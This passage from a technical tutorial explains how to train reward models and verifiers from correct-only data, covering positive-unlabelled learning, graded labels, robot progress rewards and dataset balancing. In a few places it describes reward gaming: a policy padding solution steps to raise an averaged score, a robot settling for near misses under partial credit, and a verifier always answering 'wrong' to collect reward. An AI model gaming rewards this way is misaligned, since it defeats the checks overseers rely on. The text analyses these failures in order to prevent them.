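Positive-unlabelled learning drops the claim that the policy's answers are wrong. It treats them as an unchecked pool $U$, in which an unknown subset is right. Let $P$ be the known correct answers and $\eta$ the share of $U$ that is right. Write $\ell_1$ for an answer's cross-entropy loss if its label is "right" and $\ell_0$ for its loss if the label is "wrong". With $R$ and $W$ for the right and wrong answers in the pool, the loss the team would like to minimise is

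$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_R[\ell_1] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_W[\ell_0]$$

It can't compute the second term, since it doesn't know which answers are in $W$. But it can label the whole pool wrong and measure the average loss, which is a mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_0] = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_R[\ell_0] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_W[\ell_0]$$

Solving for the last term, and using the known correct answers $P$ as a stand-in for $R$, gives

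$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_1] + \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_0]$$

Take a pool of 1,000 emails of which 400 are good, and a half-trained scorer that gives good emails 0.8 and bad ones 0.3.

| Quantity | Calculation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, labelled wrong | 400 × 1.609 + 600 × 0.357 | 858 |
| Part due to good emails, estimated from $P$ | 0.4 × 1,000 × 1.609 | 644 |
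| Remainder, due to bad emails | 858 − 644 | 214 |
| Good emails labelled right, estimated from $P$ | 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.223 | 89 |
| Corrected loss | 214 + 89 | 303 |

The remainder equals the loss on the 600 bad emails, although nobody has identified them.

If $p_P$ and $p_U$ are the probabilities of an answer in the two sets, the corrected loss is lowest at $s^* = \eta\,p_P/p_U$, the probability that an answer in the pool is right. A good email now scores 1 instead of 0.71. Because the corrected score can be read as a probability, it is easier to choose a threshold for it. The uncorrected score also rises with $p_P/p_U$, so with unlimited data both scorers would rank all answers in the same order. The correction can therefore improve the ranking only when data is limited.

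### When the estimate falls below zero

This estimate can be negative, even though a real loss can't. Suppose a large network memorises the known correct emails and gives each of them a score of 0.99, while every email in the pool gets 0.01. The estimate is then $0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.01 - 0.4 \times 4.605 = -1.83$. The actual loss on the pool is 1.85, because the scorer rejects all 400 good emails. Training would still favour this scorer because it minimises the estimate, which can keep falling as the subtracted term grows without limit.

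Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a small network to separate even from odd digits using 100 labelled even ones and 59,900 unlabelled images. The estimated loss went below zero on the training data, and the loss on test data ended up higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. Their remedy uses the fact that the loss on wrong answers can't be negative:

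$$L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_1] + \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[\ell_0] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_0]\big)$$

During training, the method computes the difference inside the brackets for each batch. If the difference falls below zero, or below a small tolerance, the next step increases it. This version had the lowest test loss of the three. New work such as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on it, and *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) applies the underlying correction to language models.

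For the emails, keeping the difference above zero prevents the scorer from rejecting the whole pool while accepting all the known correct answers. Roughly 400 of the 1,000 in the pool have to score about as well as the known correct answers. Xu and Denil point out that the loss doesn't determine which 400.

### Two experiments with simulated robots

Xu and Denil added the non-negative loss to GAIL in 2019 and tested it on three tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting an object with a robot arm, and stacking one cube on another. The scorers received only camera images as input, and there were 50 expert demonstrations for the first two tasks and 200 for stacking. All versions learned to walk. On lifting, only the version with the non-negative loss came close to the expert. On stacking, it did much better than standard GAIL but didn't reach the expert's level.

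On the lifting task, standard GAIL's scorer kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer new ones, so it was memorising. The corrected scorer continued to accept new demonstrations, and both scorers rejected clear failures. This suggests that the correction helped mainly by limiting overfitting.

In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), Żołna, Novikov and colleagues tested a fixed pool, which is closer to what a team with a stored dataset has. For each of four robot-arm tasks, they had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful. They set aside between 161 and 298 successes as demonstrations, hid the rewards of everything else, and trained a scorer to supply the missing rewards. To limit overfitting, they trained it on only half of the pool. The table gives the average return on two of the tasks. Each episode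 lasts 400 steps, and each step with the task solved earns 1.

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the pool, no scorer | 58 | 208 |
| Scorer, pool labelled wrong | 173 | 232 |
| Scorer, positive-unlabelled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction added 41 and 25 points, averaged over three runs, with standard deviations of 13 or less. On one task, training a scorer without the correction made a bigger difference than adding the correction did, perhaps because a regularised network can't fit the false labels perfectly and so still gives some successes in the pool a high score.

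### When people wrote one set and a model wrote the other

Both experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. Żołna and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random from the successes in the same recordings, so the known correct examples resembled the correct ones in the pool. The derivation depends on this resemblance when it replaces $R$ with $P$. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that an older method by Elkan and Noto makes the same assumption, that the labelled examples are a random subset of all the positives.

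Human emails are not a random subset of a policy's good emails. If people write "Sorry, can't make Friday!" and the policy writes "Thank you so much for your kind invitation", the ratio $p_P/p_U$ is high for the first style and low for the second, regardless of content. The calculation that gave −1.83 therefore applies even without memorising. The non-negative loss then forces some of the pool to score well, but the high scores may go to the emails that sound most human.

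Some evidence suggests that the correction helps even so. Xu and Denil changed the shapes of the irrelevant objects on the table so that a scorer could tell demonstrations from the policy's attempts by these shapes alone, and the corrected version still beat standard GAIL. However, this was only one visual difference in one task, whereas differences in writing style appear throughout a text.

A team can test the assumption on its own data. It checks 200 of the policy's answers by hand, keeps the 80 or so that are good, and trains a classifier to tell them from human answers to the same tasks. If the classifier beats chance on held-out pairs, the assumption fails. There are several possible remedies:

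- The policy rewrites the human answers in its own words, and someone checks a sample for new errors.
- The hand-checked good answers from the policy replace the human ones as $P$, if there are enough of them.
- The scorer reads something other than the raw text. Damani and colleagues had a language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, which made training more stable and raised the reward.

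The assumption also fails when tasks differ in difficulty. The human set has one good answer to every task, but most of the policy's good answers are to easy tasks. If the policy succeeds on a share $\eta_x$ of its attempts at task $x$, a good answer to that task gets the score $\eta/\eta_x$, capped at 1. With $\eta = 0.4$, a good answer to a task that the policy solves 80% of the time scores only 0.5. Estimating $\eta$ separately for easy and hard tasks reduces the problem.

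### Setting η

Kiryo and colleagues assume that $\eta$ is known. Methods exist for estimating it from $P$ and $U$, but they depend on the same resemblance between the two sets. If style separates the sets completely, these methods will estimate that almost nothing in the pool is right. Checking a random sample of the pool by hand is safer. If 40% of the sampled answers are right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 answers and about 5 with 400.

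Setting $\eta$ too low and setting it too high cause different problems. If the true share of correct answers is 40% and the team sets $\eta$ to 0.2, good answers score about 0.5 and bad ones still score near zero, so good answers still rank above bad ones. If it sets $\eta$ to 0.6, the non-negative loss requires about 600 of the pool's 1,000 answers to look right, and 200 of those will be wrong. Xu and Denil found the same pattern on the lifting task, where low values made the scorer reject everything, high values made it accept everything, and 0.5 worked best. Żołna and colleagues also used 0.5 and still saw a gain, although only about a quarter of their episodes were successes. When the true share is uncertain, a low value is probably better for a scorer that will guide training, because reward gaming exploits wrong answers with high scores.

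In an adversarial loop, $\eta$ should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and left a schedule for it to later work. A team can re-estimate $\eta$ by checking a small sample from each new pool.

### Learning to tell policies apart

If a scorer is going to learn who wrote an answer anyway, a team could make that the stated goal and deal with quality later. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did this with a method called POLAR. They collected answers from many language models. Each training example has a prompt, two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and an answer $b$ from another. The scorer takes a reference answer and a candidate, and the loss is

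$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

so a candidate scores higher if it comes from the same model as the reference. No answer has the label "wrong", and so there are no false negatives.

At this stage, the scorer learns to measure similarity rather than correctness. If one model makes the same mistake twice in the kennel problem, the scorer will probably give its two wrong solutions a high score when compared with each other, and a low score when either is compared with a correct solution from another model. Dou and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which people rank three answers to a prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to prefer the second-best to the worst.

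The finished 7-billion-parameter scorer agreed with human preferences on 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. Most of that gain probably doesn't come from the first stage, learning to tell models apart, because a version trained with only the second stage was also competitive on preference tests. The first stage mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table shows the average score of an 8-billion-parameter policy on 20 benchmarks.

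| Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answer | 59.7 |
| Human rankings only, with reference answer | 60.8 |
| Both stages, with reference answer | 63.2 |

Fine-tuning the policy directly on the same reference answers left it at 56.4, so the references alone don't explain the improvement.

POLAR needs a reference answer for every output it scores. Correct-only data can supply one for each training task but not for a new user request, so the method suits reinforcement learning on the recorded tasks better than best-of-N selection in deployment. It also still needs human judgments, which a team starting from correct-only data would have to collect or replace with constructed examples.

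## Making labels between right and wrong

If the only labels are 1 and 0, the email that declines dinner on Thursday gets a 0, the same as a recipe. A user could fix the email in seconds, so a team may prefer to give it an intermediate label. The scorer then has to learn to rank a near miss above nonsense and below a good answer.

Intermediate labels can also help a policy learn. Suppose a policy succeeds at a task 2% of the time and makes eight attempts in each training step. If success scores 1 and everything else scores 0, all eight attempts score 0 in 85% of steps, and an algorithm that compares attempts within a group learns nothing from those steps. If the score also reflects how far each attempt got, the policy can improve before it succeeds.

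### Three things a middle score can mean

A score of 0.5 can mean that the task is half done, that there is a 50% chance it is done, or that the policy will succeed half the time if it carries on. The table shows invented scores for a robot that has to put a pepper in a pot.

| Situation | Share of the task completed | Chance that it is already done | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|
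| The pepper lies beside the pot, and the arm is about to try again | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The pepper lies beside the pot, and the arm has shut down | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The arm has shut down, and the camera can't see whether the pepper is in the pot or behind it | 0.5 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scores with different meanings are easy to mix up because the numbers look alike, so *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* sorts 114 methods by what their scores measure.

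A scorer trained with squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore outputs 3 both for an answer that clearly deserves a 3 and for one that is equally likely to deserve a 1 or a 5. A team that needs to distinguish these cases can have the scorer predict a separate probability for each grade.

### How RoboReward gets five grades from one successful video

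For the RoboReward dataset, Lee and colleagues created examples of partial success by changing the instruction and keeping the video the same. They took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment. In one video, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, which earns a 5 for the original instruction. If the instruction is changed to placing the pepper on the shelf, the same video counts as partial progress because the robot did move the pepper. If the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot, it counts as no success.

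The rewriting has four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four new instructions, for which the video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 and 4. They may mention only visible objects, and the starting scene must not already satisfy them.
3. A small Qwen3 model writes the instructions one at a time, starting with the lowest grade.
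4. GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the grades are inconsistent, in which case the pipeline tries again.

The pipeline also cuts each successful video at early, middle and late points and keeps the original instruction. These clips get grades from 1 to 4 too. All grades follow the same rubric, which considers only the final state:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change that is relevant to the task |
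| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | All requirements are met |

The difference between a 3 and a 4 depends on which requirements are minor. If the right object is in the right place but the cloth that should be under it is missing, the grade is 4. If the object is in the wrong place, the grade is 3 at most.

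Finally, GPT-5 mini compares each example with the rubric, and the pipeline drops those whose instruction doesn't fit the video or whose grade looks wrong. The training set has 45,072 examples, including 7,337 RoboArena episodes with human scores.

GPT-5 mini is shown the proposed grade and only has to accept or reject it, so it may accept a grade that it wouldn't have chosen itself, especially when the same model planned the example. A stricter check would have a different model grade the example without being shown the intended grade, and keep the example only if the two grades match.

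The same approach works for text. The team can keep the dinner email fixed and change the instruction:

| Instruction | Grade for the same email |
|---|---|
| Decline a dinner invitation for Friday | 5 |
| Decline a dinner invitation for Friday, and include a subject line | 4 |
| Decline a dinner invitation for Thursday | 3 |
| Accept a dinner invitation for Friday | 2 |
| Give a recipe for lentil soup | 1 |

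Since the email never changes, the scorer can't predict the grade from the email alone, but it might still predict it from the instruction's length. If every 4 comes from adding a requirement, longer instructions will have lower grades on average. To prevent this, the team can add a requirement that the email already meets, such as "keep it polite", and label the result 5.

### Graded rewards in reinforcement learning

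Lee and colleagues chose grades after comparing three types of reward in Robomimic, a simulator of robot-arm tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict each type from a video: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five grades. The simulator supplied the labels. They then used each model as the reward on three tasks, with three runs per task.

Policies learned almost as quickly from either learned progress reward as from the simulator's true success signal, but did significantly worse with the learned success reward. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale, and people can assign them more consistently.

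The policies learned well from the true success signal, which is binary, so they didn't need partial credit. The problem with the learned binary reward was its mistakes. Grades may have helped because their mistakes are smaller. A wrong verdict moves a binary reward across its whole range, while an error of one grade moves a five-grade reward by a quarter of its range. The labels were accurate because they came from the simulator, so the experiment supports graded rewards in general but not any particular way of constructing the labels.

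Partial credit can also train a policy to produce near misses reliably instead of attempting full success. Suppose the reward is the grade itself. A cautious robot that always earns a 4 does better than a bold one that earns a 5 in 70% of attempts and a 1 in the rest, because the bold robot averages 3.8. The bold robot does better only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. The team can fix this by widening the gap at the top of the scale. If grades of 5, 4 and 1 earn rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, the bold robot does better whenever it succeeds more than 20% of the time.

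### Rewinding a video to imitate a setback

A grade for the whole attempt doesn't tell the policy when things went wrong. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model that estimates progress at every frame. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the label of frame $t$ is $t/T$. These labels only ever rise, so Zhang and colleagues also made videos in which they fall. They cut a demonstration at a random frame $i$ and added the previous $k$ frames in reverse order. If $R_t$ is the model's estimate after $t$ frames of the new video, the loss is

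$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_t - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_{i+t} - \frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

If Zhang and colleagues cut a 100-frame video at frame 60 and rewind 20 frames, the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. If the robot had just grasped a cup at frame 60, the new video looks as though the robot tried to pick up the cup and dropped it. Some rewound videos are physically impossible, but the team argues that this does no harm because such videos won't occur when the model is used.

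The model needs the order of the frames to tell pushing from pulling. But they also found that if every frame carries a code for its position, the model can predict progress from the position alone. They therefore gave a position code only to the first frame.

The method learned new tasks twice as well as the alternatives in simulation and improved a two-armed robot's pretrained policies fivefold. During reinforcement learning, however, the system added a bonus to the learned reward whenever a person reported that the robot had succeeded.

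### Completion rates for steps of a solution

A partly correct solution to a maths problem can be graded step by step. In PRM800K, people labelled each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was meant for ambiguous steps, but Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FreePRM* that training treats it as either positive or negative.

Completion rates can give a step a label between right and wrong without human annotators. A program cuts off a solution after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how often the final answer matches the recorded one. Math-Shepherd, a dataset of maths solutions, uses this idea.

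Suppose a solution to the kennel problem begins "The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day, and the Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 8 kg a day". The model finishes it eight times. Three of the completions correct the mistake and reach the right answer, 147, so the completion rate is 3/8, or 0.375. The team can use this number as the label $r$ in the cross-entropy loss, which is then lowest when the scorer predicts 0.375.

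The label is imprecise, because three successes in eight attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 14% to 69%. Turning the rate into a yes/no label loses more information. If one success in eight attempts is enough to label a step right, a step from which the model succeeds only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of getting that label.

Even an exact completion rate doesn't measure correctness. The false statement that 2 × 3 = 8 has a rate of 0.375 because the model can recover from it. A true but unhelpful statement, such as "There are five dogs in all", could have the same rate if it leads the model to average the two appetites. A stronger model might recover from the false statement every time, which would give it a rate of 1. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes verifiers that judge whether a step is correct from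 those that estimate whether the solution will reach the correct answer. A team should choose between these before it makes labels. Completion rates suit a search deciding which partial solution to continue, but they can mislead a user who wants to know where the mistake is.

They also take a lot of computation, since eight continuations from each of ten steps means writing 80 endings for one solution. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, add that the method doesn't use the worked solution, which is often already in the data. They have a language model compare each step of a new solution with the relevant steps of the reference, explain its verdict, and label the step +1 or −1. This used less than half as many tokens as a method based on continuations. When they sampled 256 answers to each problem and weighted the votes by their step verifier, accuracy on MATH-500 was 32.4%, compared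 with 31.2% for a verifier trained only on final answers.

Rizvi and colleagues also average the step labels to grade a whole solution. If three steps are right and one is wrong, the average is 0.5. A policy could game this average by padding. Splitting one of the right steps into three raises the average to 0.67 without improving the solution.

### An "unsure" option that can collapse

FreePRM avoids continuations by giving every step the label of the final answer. If the kennel solution ends in 49, all of its steps count as wrong, including "3 × 5 = 15" if it appears. To limit the damage from such labels, the verifier divides its probability for each step among three options: right ($p_r$), wrong ($p_w$) and a buffer ($p_b$), which means "unsure". The loss counts the buffer as agreeing with either label:

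$$L = \begin{cases} -\log(p_r + p_b) & \text{if the label is ``right''} \\ -\log(p_w + p_b) & \text{if the label is ``wrong''} \end{cases}$$

With $p_b = 0.8$, the loss on a step is at most 0.22, whichever label the step has. But with $p_b = 1$, the loss is zero on every step, so label collapse can happen again, this time with the verifier predicting "unsure" for every step instead of "correct".

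To prevent this collapse, Sun and colleagues use a random draw at each step that keeps the buffer in the loss with probability $p_b$ and otherwise leaves it out, so that the verifier has to choose between right and wrong. They present a proof that training then moves away from the collapsed solution. But that solution still has a low average loss, only 0.008 when $p_b = 0.999$ and the rest is split evenly, because the draw almost always keeps the buffer. The rare draws that leave it out may be enough to push the verifier back towards a verdict, but a team that uses this method should track the average buffer probability during training.

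FreePRM's combined score on ProcessBench was 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a model trained from the same base on Math-Shepherd's step labels and 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K's human labels. In a test with a fifth of the data, the random draw raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3. Putting extra weight on the last step, where the final answer is the best guide to correctness, raised it further to 49.1, so most of the gain came from this weighting. The results look noisy, since training on 40% of the data gave a lower score (41.7) than training on 20%.

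### Setbacks that the labels don't show

The November 2026 survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* argues that a scorer learns only the differences that its labels mark. Any other differences have to be learned from pretraining or other data. Labelling frame $t$ of $T$ as $t/T$ treats elapsed time as progress. If a robot spends the first 60 of 100 frames reaching for a drawer handle, the label reaches 0.6 before the drawer has moved. Successful demonstrations also never show a robot wiping a table without removing the stain, or putting books on a shelf and then knocking the shelf over.

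According to the survey, rewinding doesn't fill this gap because real setbacks look different from reversed successes. A dropped cup falls and may roll away, whereas a rewound cup returns smoothly to where it started, with the gripper retracing its path. The survey makes similar objections to RoboReward's methods. Clips teach a scorer to give unfinished attempts partial credit, and rewritten instructions teach it to compare the instruction with the video, but in a real failure the instruction stays the same and the robot puts the object in the wrong place.

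This last objection seems weaker than the others. A scorer's input doesn't show whether the pipeline changed the instruction or the robot made a mistake. A video of a pepper going into a pot, paired with an instruction to put it on the shelf, shows an object in the wrong place, but it lacks the visible signs of a real failure, such as a fumbled grasp or a hesitant movement.

The survey also tested 27 scorers on 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies. The table shows how well some of the scorers followed the order of frames in successful videos and how well they detected falls, moments when the task state got worse.

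| Scorer | Correlation with elapsed time in successes | Share of falls found | F1 on falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0% | 0.00 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.81 | 4% | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 0.37 |

A clock gets a perfect score in the first column, so that common measure can't show whether a scorer can judge performance on the task. RoboReward missed nearly all the falls but still ranked whole attempts well, and the top tenth of its ranking contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. This difference makes sense because RoboReward learned to grade finished attempts in five coarse steps, while the test on falls applied it to increasingly long opening segments of a video. Its labels seem good enough for choosing or filtering attempts, but not for rewarding a policy moment by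 moment.

The survey argues against rewinding but did not test ReWiND. Including real setbacks in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. VLAC-Cut learned from attempts with failures and recoveries, and it still missed almost three quarters of the falls.

### The case for real failures

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that labs should publish bad robot behaviour instead of discarding it. They tested three reward models, including ReWiND, on RoboArena attempts that people had scored. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72–77% of the time on picking and placing, but only 52–62% of the time on tool use. Guessing would give 50%. In one video of a failed pouring task, nuts spill outside the plate while ReWiND's reward keeps rising.

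Tian and colleagues then added real failures to the prompt of one of the models, which uses GPT-5 to judge progress. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each frame of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The model generated these rewards; Tian and colleagues sampled ten sets and kept one whose totals agreed with the human preference.

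Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected failures on a much larger scale. Their dataset has 124,354 attempts by a learned policy at 85 simulated tasks, and 85,969 of the attempts failed. For 29,500 attempts, they labelled what went wrong and how progress changed. They divide each task into phases and each phase into steps. Progress at a given moment is the share of each phase's steps that the robot has completed and not since undone, averaged over all phases.

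Suppose moving a pot has two phases of two steps each: grasp and lift, then move and place. After the robot lifts the pot, progress is 0.5. If the pot slips, both steps become invalid and progress returns to 0. Progress does not rise while the robot waits, as it would if the label were based on elapsed time.

The reward model trained on these labels had an average progress error of 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.254 for RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues also used the labels to train rewards for a policy on five tasks:

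| Reward | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 38.0% |
| Simulator's success signal | 40.8% |
| Learned progress and success | 40.0% |
| Learned progress and success, with penalties for predicted failures | 50.6% |

Progress scores alone were no better than a plain success signal, even though the model had learned them from natural failures. Results improved when the reward also penalised particular kinds of failure. This suggests that labelling what went wrong can help more than measuring the robot's progress more finely.

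Defenders of constructed labels can reply that neither study compares the two kinds of failure fairly. Tian and colleagues didn't try constructed failures in the same prompts. They also ranked attempts by adding up the rewards from every frame, which favours long videos. For example, a success whose reward rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 40 frames totals about 20, while a failure that stalls at 0.3 for 100 frames totals 30.

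Zhao and colleagues tested their model on new attempts at the simulated tasks it had trained on, while RoboReward had not trained on those tasks. When they trained their model on only 10 of the 50 tasks, its error across all 50 rose to 0.176. That is still lower than RoboReward's error, but their model had already trained in the same simulator.

Constructed labels can also cover more cases than real failures. Real failures come only from robots and tasks that someone has already run, while instructions can be rewritten for any successful video. RoboReward's error on its own benchmark rose sharply without constructed negatives, although most of that benchmark came from the same pipeline as the negatives. Tian and colleagues themselves want synthetic failures to complement real ones. A team with only correct examples can reasonably start with constructed labels, then collect real examples of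 setbacks if it needs a score that falls when something goes wrong.

### Why each construction method needs a range of grades

A simple way to get intermediate labels is to give each construction method a fixed score, such as 1 for untouched answers, 0.5 for truncated ones and 0 for mismatched pairs. The scorer can then fit the labels by recognising the method, which only requires checking whether the answer is on topic and ends properly. The email that declines dinner on Thursday passes both checks and scores 1. An email that lacks only the sender's name scores 0.5, and so does one that stops after "Dear Anna". A policy trained on these scores could earn 0.5 by writing half a sentence on the right topic.

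ReWiND gives every frame of a video a fixed score of 0 when the video is unrelated to the instruction, which is reasonable. But a score of 0 would be wrong for a video in which the pepper went into the pot instead of onto the shelf, because that attempt deserves partial credit.

A team can measure the problem by calculating how much of the variation in grades the method alone predicts. The table applies when four methods supply equal numbers of examples and the grades in each range are equally common.

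| Untouched | Mismatched | Truncated | Edited | Variance predicted by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 86% |
| 5 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 59% |

In the first row, a scorer can reach zero loss by recognising only the method. In the second, it still has to judge how serious the damage is, but it can rule out a 5 for any truncated or edited answer. RoboReward has this weakness because its clips and rewritten instructions never get the top grade.

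The last row adds harmless changes. The email is still a 5 without its unnecessary final sentence, and the robot's video is still a 5 if it ends just after the pepper lands in the pot. Borrowing answers from similar tasks produces some mismatched pairs that deserve a 2 or a 3. In every case, the grade should come from applying a rubric to the finished example, not from the method that produced it.

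The team can then grade a few dozen examples from each method by hand and, within each method, compare the scorer's ranking with their own. If the scorer can't rank the truncated emails against one another, it has probably learned to recognise truncation but not to judge how much is missing.

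## Combining the sources into one training set

The team with 10,000 correct pairs can now build its training set. It takes 12,000 wrong options from the 4,000 classification tasks. For each of the 6,000 open-ended tasks, it creates a mismatched pair and a damaged answer, and samples a wrong answer from its policy.

| Task type | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 4,000 | 12,000 | 25% |
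| Open-ended | 6,000 | 18,000 | 25% |
| Total | 10,000 | 30,000 | 25% |

With only the mismatched pairs, half of the open-ended examples would be right, and the task type alone would help to predict the label.

### Which wrong answers for which task

Classification tasks already list their wrong options, so they need no other source of negatives. Open-ended tasks need a mixture of sources because, as Agrawal and colleagues note, random negatives are often too easy, edits can leave traces, and model-written negatives need checking.

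Sampled answers take the most work to collect. If the policy succeeds in 40% of attempts, the team needs about 10,000 samples to get 6,000 failures. A person or a judge model then has to separate the failures from the 4,000 successes.

The policy's successes are also useful for removing a shortcut that remains in the set. All 6,000 right answers to open-ended tasks are unedited human text, and so are the 6,000 mismatched answers. Unedited human text is therefore right half the time, while edited text and the policy's text are never right. A scorer can cut its loss on these tasks from 0.562 to 0.347 just by recognising which of these three kinds of text an answer is. To prevent this, the team replaces a third of the right answers with harmlessly edited versions and another third with the policy's successes.

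| Open-ended text | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, untouched | 2,000 | 6,000 mismatched | 25% |
| Edited | 2,000 | 6,000 damaged | 25% |
| Written by the policy | 2,000 | 6,000 failures | 25% |

Each task still has one right answer and three wrong ones.

### How many wrong answers, and how much each one counts

A ratio of three wrong answers to each right one is reasonable for training with cross-entropy, where the imbalance mainly shifts the scores. It is riskier in reinforcement learning, where a verifier can get 75% of the maximum reward by always answering "wrong". The verifier in *Critique to Verify* tended to do this. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which describes a verifier for scientific answers, uses equal numbers of right and wrong examples in its reinforcement learning stage.

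The team can balance the classes by weighting or by resampling. Each task here has three wrong answers, so Solway's weight of 1/5 for each of five negatives becomes 1/3, and together the wrong answers count as much as the right one. Resampling uses one of the three wrong answers on each pass through the data. This cuts a pass from 40,000 examples to 20,000 and halves its computation, but a single pass leaves out two thirds of the wrong answers.

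Weighting is therefore better if the team can run only one pass over the data or has reason to stop after one. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, found that reward models memorised their data heavily and that performance collapsed on a second pass. Repeating every right answer three times to balance the classes would be unwise for the same reason.

Weights can also lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded if the network could separate the classes in its training data. Once a network fits every example, there is little loss left to weight. Penalizing large network parameters restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance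 Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on a set of small images. A single pass through the data probably ends before this becomes a problem, but after longer training the weights may no longer set the base rate behind the scores.

### Separate labels, pairs or groups

Separate right/wrong labels are the natural choice if the team wants probabilities. They also teach the scorer to rank answers. For a right answer with score $z_+$ and a wrong one with score $z_-$, both before $\sigma$,

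$$-\log \sigma(z_+) - \log\big(1-\sigma(z_-)\big) \;\geq\; -\log \sigma(z_+ - z_-)$$

so the cross-entropy loss on the two answers is never smaller than the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair, and a low value of one guarantees a low value of the other. The reverse isn't true, since the pairwise loss can be low even when a threshold of 0.5 approves both answers.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) compared pairwise training with training on separate labels in over 12,000 runs. They trained small scorers on language models' representations of answers, with simulated annotators who made mistakes in 5% to 38% of comparisons. Separate labels generally led to better selection among 500 answers, and their performance fell less as mistakes became more common, but pairwise training did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.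 The labels came from preferences, so the 10% figure may not apply to constructed negatives, but the result suggests using separate labels for a set that the team hasn't cleaned well.

Pairwise training takes less compute with a grouped loss. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on six answers to each problem, $k$ of them right, with the loss averaged over all $k(6-k)$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With three right and three wrong, the model scores six answers to get nine comparisons, whereas nine separate pairs would require scoring 18. In the running example, each group has four answers and gives three comparisons. All the answers in a group have to be in the same training batch.

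The team can also compare answers to different tasks, so that the scores for all tasks are on one scale. Li and colleagues compared every right answer in a batch of eight with all eight wrong ones. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved their reward models, especially when the answers to a single task were of similar quality. The ratio of right to wrong answers should be the same for every task, as it is here, or the scorer can get some comparisons right from the task alone.

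### What to train on first

Li and colleagues tested the common idea of training on easy negatives, such as mismatched pairs, before hard ones, and also tried the reverse. Neither order changed benchmark accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points. However, they trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen model. With a fixed penalty on the layer's weights, that problem has a single best solution, which training can reach from any starting point, so the order was unlikely to affect the result.

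The case for ordering the data by label quality is stronger when the whole model is trained. Liu and colleagues found that Vera did better when it trained on the noisy knowledge-base statements first and the cleaner question-answering data second than when it trained on either source alone or a mixture of both. They didn't reweight the sources, so the cleaner statements would have made up only 6% of a mixture, which may explain why mixing did worse. The reward model in *Command A* also learned from about 4 million lower-quality samples before about 350,000 high-quality ones. The bug detectors of He and colleagues did best when they trained on real bugs last.

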